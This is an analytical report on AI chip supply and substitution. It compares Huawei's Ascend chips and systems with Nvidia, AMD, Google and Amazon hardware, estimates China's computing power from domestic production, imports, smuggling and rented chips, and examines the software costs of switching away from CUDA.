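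Peak figures probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's 16-bit speed on paper, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance, according to McGuire. Geopolitical Monitor puts the figure at only about 40%. Part of the shortfall comes from software, which Huawei can still improve.

### Joining weak chips into one system

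A company that can get only weak chips can use more of them. If n chips divide a model between them, they do the arithmetic and read the weights n times as fast, but they also have to exchange results:

time for a step = (time on one chip ÷ n) + time spent exchanging results

Three 950PRs could generate a token in 15 milliseconds, compared with 21 for one H100, if exchanging data between the three chips took no time. Huawei's strategy is to make this exchange fast enough for hundreds or thousands of chips to work as one computer.

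Huawei's **CloudMatrix 384** links 384 Ascend 910C chips across sixteen racks, twelve for the chips and four for networking. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, fits 72 GPUs into one rack. CloudMatrix does about 300 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and the Nvidia rack about 180, so Huawei gets 1.7 times the speed from more than five times as many chips. Tom's Hardware reports that CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power, so it uses more than twice as much electricity per operation.

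Geopolitical Monitor considers this an acceptable trade-off for Beijing, which cares more about having computing power it controls than about efficiency. That seems right as long as China has spare electricity.

Some of the power goes to connecting the cabinets. Copper cables are cheap and reliable, but Xu said that they can connect two cabinets at most. Larger systems need optical links, which use power at both ends to turn electrical signals into light and back. For a planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, TechNode reports, Huawei says that 5,500 optical units of its own design will replace 40,000 ordinary ones and save more than 550 kilowatts. The system would have needed almost ten ordinary units per chip, and the power saved could run about 300 Rubin GPUs.

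The full Atlas 950 SuperPoD will join 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, 32 of them for communications, and occupy 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's coming Rubin system and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was then counting each GPU as two chips. If the Nvidia system is counted as 72 GPUs, Huawei's has about 114 times as many chips. Huawei's comparison therefore implies that one Rubin GPU has about 17 times the computing power of one Ascend 950DT, the same gap that McGuire forecast.

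Jin (2026) reports in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* that the system Huawei presented in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips. In the headline, Jin describes it as several times faster than Nvidia's NVL144, an earlier name for the Rubin rack. This is wrong for peak arithmetic speed, since 1,024 Ascend 950s do about 1.02 million trillion 8-bit operations per second and the Nvidia rack does 1.26 million trillion. The Huawei system is ahead in memory, with about seven times the capacity and three times the total bandwidth if its chips are 950DTs.

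The network matters as much as the chips. In a Blackwell rack, all 72 GPUs can send data to one another at 0.9 TB/s at the same time. In CloudMatrix, the figure is 0.4 TB/s across 384 chips. Huawei cannot sustain such speeds among all 8,192 chips in the SuperPoD, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the data. Data leaving a Blackwell rack also slows, to about 0.1 TB/s per chip.

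How much the network slows a system depends on the model. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", made up of many parts, only a few of which work on any one token. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion weights but uses only about 37 billion per token, according to Tom's Hardware. Spreading the experts over a large system lets each weak chip hold and read just a few of them, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI considers this a good match for Huawei's systems, but argues that there is too little evidence from real use to conclude that the systems make up for the weaker chips.

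### Who could switch

The next table shows how many chips of each kind would match one Rubin, first for work limited by arithmetic speed, such as training, and then for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating answers. It compares 8-bit speeds, except for Google's chips, for which only 4-bit figures are available.

| Chip | To match a Rubin's arithmetic | To match its bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
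| AMD MI455X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Google TPU 8t | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Google TPU 8i | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 17.5 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (planned) | 8.8 | 2.0 |

For an American AI developer, AMD's chip is the closest substitute for Nvidia's Rubin on performance. It is faster at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision and has more memory and higher memory bandwidth. AMD now also connects 72 GPUs in one system, as Nvidia does. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD has signed major deals with Microsoft and Anthropic.

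Google's and Amazon's chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, but their makers also sell them in large systems. A server with 144 Trainium3s has the same 8-bit speed as Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. The older Ironwood TPU (TPUv7) is already generally available and comes in pods of 9,216 chips, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. Each chip does about 4.6 PFLOPS, close to a B300. A developer that needs twice as many chips may not mind if each costs half as much and the system connects them well. So an American developer cut off by Nvidia would have good alternatives on performance, if it could get enough of them.

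A company outside both the United States and China can often choose between American chips and Huawei's. Huawei planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters abroad on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The cluster of 950DTs that opened that month is in China but meant for foreign customers, and it cost about $150 million (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)). Such a service could be a reasonable substitute for American chips in running trained models, where the gap in bandwidth is moderate, but a poor one for training a leading model.

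The H200 is the right chip for measuring a supplier's leverage over a Chinese developer, because it is the best one the developer can buy, and a threat to stop sales can deprive the developer only of chips it could otherwise buy. Washington does not allow the sale of Rubin to China, so a comparison with Rubin shows how much that ban holds the developer back.

Matching one H200 takes about two 950DTs for training but only about 1.2 for generating answers. If the 950DT falls as far short of its specifications as DeepSeek found the 910C did, it would take about 2.6 for training and 1.6 for generating answers. The 950DT is therefore a fairly close substitute for a company that mainly serves users, and a more distant one for a company that trains large models.

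The 960DT should have the same 8-bit speed as the H200, with twice the bandwidth and memory. McGuire did not expect Huawei to have such a chip until late 2027, or to sell it widely until 2028. If Huawei delivers it in early 2027, a threat to withhold the H200 will be much weaker against any Chinese company that can get enough 960DTs.

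## How much computing power a cut-off buyer can still get

China is the best test case for what a buyer can get after a cut-off, because the United States has restricted its access to AI chips since 2022. Chinese companies still get computing power from four sources: chips made in China, foreign chips they imported legally, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in other countries. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how much each source provides, mostly from data up to the end of 2025.

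| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then. A companion article in ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. The match is reassuring, but the ranges are so wide that it could be luck.

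A cut-off would affect the four sources differently. Chips already in China would keep running whatever Washington does, although Nvidia won't repair the smuggled ones. Chinese companies can lose access to rented chips as soon as a cloud company closes their accounts. On these figures, a complete cut-off would immediately remove about 36% of the computing power that Chinese companies use. After that, growth would depend mainly on Chinese factories.

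### What limits Chinese production

By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei designed nearly four-fifths of the Chinese-made computing power. Each of its Ascend chips needs logic dies and memory, and whichever is scarcer limits output:

chips = the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

**Logic dies.** Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, China's largest. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and lowers the yield. Large dies suffer most. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die, the share of dies without a defect is roughly

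yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The yield would be 18% for the Ascend 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm², and 35% for the Ascend 950's, which are about 400 mm². Each chip uses two dies, so one wafer would provide enough working dies for about nine Ascend 910Cs or 31 Ascend 950s, ignoring the wasted edge of the wafer.

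The 70% yield is illustrative. At that yield, a million Ascend 950s would need about 32,000 wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even if the real yield were half as good, Huawei would need only about one month of that capacity.

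SMIC is slow, however. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an analyst who says SMIC is also running at 98% of its capacity. Huawei could get more wafers only by displacing other customers, and it would then wait about eight months for the chips.

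**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** Huawei's main Chinese supplier of HBM is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. A much smaller company, XMC, is also starting production. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that about 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of around 25%.

Suppose a wafer holds 500 memory dies. At CXMT's yields, 175 of them work, which is enough for 21 stacks of eight layers, and about 15 of those stacks work. If an accelerator needs four stacks, the wafer supplies fewer than four accelerators. With yields of 90% at both stages, the same wafer would provide about 50 working stacks.

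CXMT is expanding quickly. Wang and colleagues estimate that it could start about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026, and they forecast 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing the chips that use it. If CXMT expanded steadily during 2026, it started about 210,000 wafers that year, but only the 86,000 or so started by the end of July could end up in chips finished by the end of December.

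CXMT could make more HBM by making less of its other memory, since its 30,000 HBM wafers a month are only about 9% of its total. But ordinary memory earns higher margins, and CXMT gets more than three times as many bits of it from each wafer. CXMT's stock market prospectus did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, and their forecast already allows for that. The shortage therefore results partly from a commercial choice that Beijing could reverse, though CXMT would need more equipment to convert its lines.

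So far, the supply of HBM has limited Huawei's output more than the supply of dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but expected Huawei to complete only 805,000 chips. For 2026, they calculated that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs if it had HBM for every die, but only about 300,000 with the HBM that CXMT could supply. They also report that Chinese officials in trade talks asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC, which is consistent with HBM being the tighter limit.

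The exception is the Ascend 950PR, because CXMT already makes plenty of the slower memory it probably uses. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of these chips in 2026 and that this would still not satisfy demand. SMIC's yields and long production times may limit production of the 950PR more than memory does.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source and matching that memory to the chips that could use it. The last column below converts Epoch AI's chip counts into H100-equivalents, using 8-bit speed for the 950 and 16-bit speed for the 910C.

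| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power in total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure rises to only 6%.

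Huawei reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The match supports the estimate less than it seems to, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's own target for the 950PR. The number of 910Cs is also uncertain, since part of it depends on the amount of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI inferred that amount from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative.

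Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is almost twice the 2025 figure. Their estimates for Chinese HBM are close. Patel and colleagues expected enough for 250,000–300,000 chips, and Epoch AI expects enough for 240,000. They differ on the rest. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then designed the 950PR around it.

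The foreign stockpile should run out during 2026. Epoch AI therefore also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The gap between the two companies' computing power is

gap = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM)

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as CXMT and XMC can supply to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power is almost 200-fold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11-fold by 2028 as CXMT expands, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to rise to about 9-fold as its chips improve. Huawei would then produce just under a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million, still a gap of about 100-fold.

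Even large-scale smuggling would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

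The 1% figure is probably the low end of Huawei's future output, because it leaves out chips without HBM. In 2026 the 950PR alone provides computing power equal to 1.6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips would use slower memory, but Huawei plans to release a 960PR in the third quarter of 2027. If that chip uses the same kind of memory as the 950PR, Huawei's output could be noticeably above 1% of Nvidia's.

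Huawei also comes closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. With Chinese HBM alone, the chips it ships would have 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026 and the United States to produce 6.89 million, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's range is 155,000–400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. By either estimate, Huawei's output is a few percent of America's at most.

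### Why the Chinese market leader is a small supplier worldwide

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Tom's Hardware describes it as on course to dominate the Chinese market. But Nvidia's data-centre business took in $12 billion about every ten days in the October quarter. Huawei could lead the Chinese market now that Nvidia has left it and still be unable to supply what Nvidia used to. Strong demand for Huawei's chips also partly reflects a shortage. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%, and buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues.

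Published figures for Nvidia's own share of the Chinese market range from zero to two-thirds. They are easier to reconcile than they look, because they describe different periods:

- Analysts at Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024, when it could freely sell the H20.
- Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts it at 55% for 2025. Nvidia lost its H20 sales partway through that year.
- Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that it had "dropped to zero", meaning current sales.
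- Bernstein's 8% is a forecast for the coming years.

The research firm TrendForce predicted in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would have about half of the high-end market in 2026. Sales of the H200 stalled after that forecast, so the Chinese share could be much higher.

These figures all cover sales inside China and leave out rented chips. Sales in one year are also a poor guide to how many chips companies bought earlier and still use. If nearly all the smuggled and rented chips in ChinaTalk's estimate are Nvidia's, then Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Chinese companies could therefore still do most of their computing on Nvidia chips even if Nvidia's sales in China fell to zero.

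### Legal imports and stockpiles

Most of the chips that China imported legally are H20s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them before the April 2025 ban, along with roughly 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. In arithmetic speed, the 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. But each H20 has about 20% more memory bandwidth than an H100, so in bandwidth they are equivalent to about 1.8 million. China's legal imports therefore give it a lot of capacity for serving users but only a modest amount for training.

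Nvidia's H200 could have added much more computing power. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips have more computing power than all of China's earlier legal imports combined, and about two-thirds as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a stalemate in which Washington required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia's hardware mainly abroad. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). A buyer's own government can therefore block chips that the seller's government has allowed.

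Chinese companies also stockpiled components. On 2 December 2024, the US government announced controls on HBM and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Altogether, China obtained about 13 million stacks. A 910C needs eight, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls.

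These stockpiles gave Huawei about two years. They also make Chinese production look more independent than it is, since chips with foreign HBM account for about 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Much smuggling is never discovered, so Epoch AI put the likely total at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

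ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000. It combines the think tank CNAS's figure of 140,000 for 2024 with 312,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a simulation that draws thousands of random values for the unknown quantities and counts how often each total appears. The simulation's median was originally 240,000, but it rose by 30% after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, and another case of that size could raise it again.

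Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total computing power, whereas ChinaTalk puts the smuggled share at only 16%. Most of the difference comes from rented chips, which ChinaTalk includes in its total and Epoch AI appears to exclude. If ChinaTalk left out rented chips and used Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 instead of its own 452,000, its smuggled share would also be 33%.

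Even the higher estimate would be only a few percent of the world's AI chips. But smuggled chips can be useful to a Chinese company out of proportion to their number, because many are top models that it cannot get at home any other way. A large cluster of smuggled chips is harder to keep running, since Nvidia won't service it.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to import. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to the company over the internet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It suggests that Chinese companies preferred these sites to American ones because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.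 TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called this arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents is the least certain part of its total, because cloud companies do not publish who uses their chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is all the American-designed computing power available for rent, so the real figure is probably much closer to the lower bound. Hutong Research, cited by Kok and colleagues, estimates that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power, which is close to ChinaTalk's 36%.

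ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is hard to reconcile with Carnegie's account, and the reasoning is weak. The chips exchange data constantly during training, but they are all in the same place, so a delay between Malaysia and Beijing hardly matters. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

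Rented computing power was also set to grow faster than Chinese production. IFP projected that the rented total would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is twice Huawei's total output for 2026.

ABC News reports that IFP expected rented chips to make up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2027. If 2.8 million rented chips were a third, China would need another 5.6 million at home, about three times what ChinaTalk found there. IFP seems to have expected large imports, very fast growth in Chinese production, or both. If neither happened, losing access to rented chips would remove much more than a third of Chinese companies' supply.

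The US government restricted this kind of renting in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the change "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back plans for new data centres. Smaller developers such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, may suffer most because they own few chips and would have to rent from Chinese cloud companies that compete with them.

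Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates the combined effect of ending rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. In 2027, the computing power installed in the United States would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would lose half of their computing power. By 2030, the ratio would be 17 to 1 if Chinese factories expand slowly and 5 to 1 if they expand quickly.

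China has enough data-centre capacity to house many more chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts there, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. China's data-centre capacity is therefore over 40% of the American figure, while its computing power is about a sixth of the rest of the world's. Not all of these data centres are suitable for AI, but China is clearly shorter of chips than of places to put them.

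To train a leading model, a company also needs enough chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

### Doing more with fewer chips

A company that cannot get more chips can try to reduce the number it needs. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, describes this as the Chinese response to export controls. A training method that gives the same result with half the computing power helps the company as much as doubling its chips would.

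A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose a leading company has r times as much computing power for training as a follower. Each year, better methods divide the computing power needed for a given result by g, and the follower's own supply grows by a factor of h. The follower can match the leader's current model after

t = ln r ÷ ln(g × h) years

If r is 6, g is 3 and h is 2, the follower needs one year. If a cut-off stops its supply from growing, so that h is 1, it needs about 20 months. These values are illustrative, but they show that better methods shorten the delay and that chips still matter. The leader can usually adopt the same methods, and it has a new model by the time the follower catches up with the old one.

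Distillation is a more direct shortcut, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the computing power that went into the stronger model without paying for it. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes this as a new challenge to chip restrictions and reports US officials' warnings that some forms could violate intellectual property protections.

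Distillation has two weaknesses as a substitute for chips. A Chinese developer that distils an American model still depends on an American supplier, which can try to block it. Distillation also saves computing power mainly during training. The finished model needs chips for every answer it gives, so a company with 100 million users still needs a great many chips. Distillation can reduce that number only if it produces a smaller model that is good enough.

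### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in performance than the difference in computing power would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models on benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

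With the same values of g and h as before, a three-month delay would correspond to a difference in computing power of only about 1.6 times, not 6. Several things could explain the discrepancy. American companies spread their chips over many projects and users, and a Chinese company may put a larger share of its chips into a single model. Distillation also helps it catch up. Benchmarks may miss some of the difference, and companies may have stronger models they have not released.

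Other estimates of the gap are larger. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months and the difference in computing power at about seven times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models may fall nine months behind. Raschka's is the most recent measurement and has the clearest method, but it applies only to the best open-weight model and the abilities that the benchmarks test.

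Even a three-month gap would not prove that Chinese companies can do without American chips, because they appear to have used American chips to get that close. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government began to examine Chinese rentals of Nvidia chips after the release of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Alibaba and ByteDance also seem to have trained their best models on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's later V4 model runs on Ascends, but running a finished model is easier than training one.

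A cut-off also takes time to affect models. The Chinese models available in December 2026 depended little on the chips their developers could get after the November restrictions. Tencent expects the restrictions to delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, so the first real evidence of their effect should come from the models that Chinese companies release in 2027.

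## Software and the cost of switching chips

A buyer that finds enough rival chips still has to make its software run well on them. DeepSeek, for example, could not complete its training run on Ascend chips. Much of the software that AI developers use relies on CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia has built over two decades and that works only with Nvidia chips.

### The layers between a model and a chip

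Developers usually write a model in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, where one line might multiply two large grids of numbers. A compiler turns that line into instructions for a particular chip, and libraries supply ready-made code for common operations. The chip runs a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one or a few operations. When a model runs on many chips, communication software passes results between them.

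| Layer | Nvidia (CUDA) | Google TPU | AMD (ROCm) | Huawei Ascend (CANN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch with an adapter | PyTorch, JAX | MindSpore, PyTorch with an adapter |
| Compiler | nvcc, Triton | XLA | HIP compiler, Triton | CANN's own |
| Libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | mostly part of XLA | ROCm libraries, AITER | CANN operator library |
| Language for kernels | CUDA C++, Triton | Pallas | HIP, Triton | AscendC, TileLang |
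| Communication | NCCL | mostly part of XLA | RCCL | HCCL |

A developer who writes only PyTorch never works directly with CUDA. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said this is why customers hardly mention CUDA any more, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). Amazon similarly says that moving a PyTorch model to its Trainium3 chip takes a one-line change, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*.

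AMD and Amazon both sell alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but a model that runs on them may run slowly. Its speed depends on kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on the chip and control which data moves into its small internal memory and when. *HipKittens* (2025), a study of AMD's software, measured PyTorch's built-in kernel for part of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. On AMD's MI355X, it reached 259 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of the chip's peak. AMD's own library did only somewhat better, and its fastest kernels were in assembly language, which is slow to write because programmers must specify every instruction. Internal Amazon documents called CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, a major obstacle to adoption of Amazon's chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), which retells a Business Insider report.

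### Why users attract more users

CUDA has what economists call a network effect. Each developer who uses it makes it a little more useful to the next one by reporting bugs, publishing code and learning skills that other companies can hire for.

Suppose 100 firms use chip A, and each gains $10,000 a year from every other firm on the same platform. Chip B would save each firm $500,000 a year. A firm that switched alone would save $500,000 but lose $990,000 in shared benefits, so no firm switches first, even though each would be $500,000 better off if they all switched together. Once 25 firms have switched, the next would get $750,000 a year with B or $740,000 with A, so it switches too, and the rest have even more reason to.

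AMD offered few such benefits. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD 2.0*, PyTorch's automatic tests did not run on AMD's MI300X until late 2024, so a change to PyTorch could break its support for the chip without anyone noticing.

The network effect now extends to AI models, which learn to program from public code. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, cites tests in which models wrote a working CUDA kernel on the first attempt 44–53% of the time, but a working AscendC kernel at most 2.1% of the time. The study suggests that the models had seen too little AscendC code.

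### When switching pays

A buyer gains by switching if

s × T > K + L

Here, s is the saving per year, T is how many years the buyer will use the new chips, K is the one-off switching cost, and L is the value of the performance the buyer loses over those years. In this example, the rival's chips are 20% cheaper, the buyer uses them for three years, and weaker software loses it performance worth 5% of its chip spending. To switch, the small firm needs four engineers for a year and the laboratory needs 200, at $400,000 each.

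| | Small firm | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chip spending per year | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Saving over three years (s × T) | $1.2 million | $3 billion |
| Switching cost (K) | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Lost performance (L) | $0.3 million | $750 million |
| Result of switching | loses $0.7 million | gains $2.17 billion |

Large buyers escape lock-in first because their switching costs are lower relative to what they spend on chips. The laboratory spends 2,500 times as much on chips as the small firm but only 50 times as much on switching, because a team writes a kernel once and then copies it to every chip.

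If AI agents cut the switching cost K by 90%, the small firm would gain $740,000 by switching, while the laboratory's gain would grow by only about 3%. The laboratory's decision depends more on L, the share of its spending that the rival's software would waste. If that share were 20% instead of 5%, the laboratory would gain nothing by switching, even if K were zero.

The switching cost, K, includes testing as well as programming. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and because they round as they go, the order can change a model's answers. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the accuracy of one model, GLM-4.6, on the same science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85% depending on which company served it. A score near zero must come from a faulty set-up rather than rounding, but a company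 that changes chips still has to find such faults before customers use the model.

A buyer can also incur part of K again with each new generation of chips. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin uses almost the same instructions as Blackwell, but AMD's MI455X uses a completely different set from the MI355X. A buyer that tuned its kernels for the MI355X has to redo much of that work for the MI455X.

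A rival can pay a large buyer to switch. AMD gave OpenAI and Meta rights to its shares, which Shan and colleagues calculate could be worth about 105% of what the two companies pay for AMD's new racks. OpenAI and Meta get the full amount only if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. AMD is also investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. AMD has little reason to offer a small firm anything similar.

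### Who has already switched

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that two of the best models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were trained and run mostly on TPUs and Trainium. Anthropic does not disclose which chips trained which model, so the split between TPUs and Trainium is unknown.

| Chip | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 (with Trainium) | Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 (with Trainium) |
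| Amazon Trainium | Claude Opus 4.5 (with TPUs), Amazon's Nova Pro (with Nvidia) | Claude, on over a million Trainium2 chips |
| AMD Instinct | some of Meta's models | tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei's Pangu, some of Zhipu's models, reportedly part of DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek V4 |

The evidence for AMD is the most limited. Fierce Network reports that by July 2026, OpenAI had run what it calls GPT-class workloads on AMD's new racks for three months. Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, but AMD says the first gigawatt will not start to arrive until the first half of 2027.

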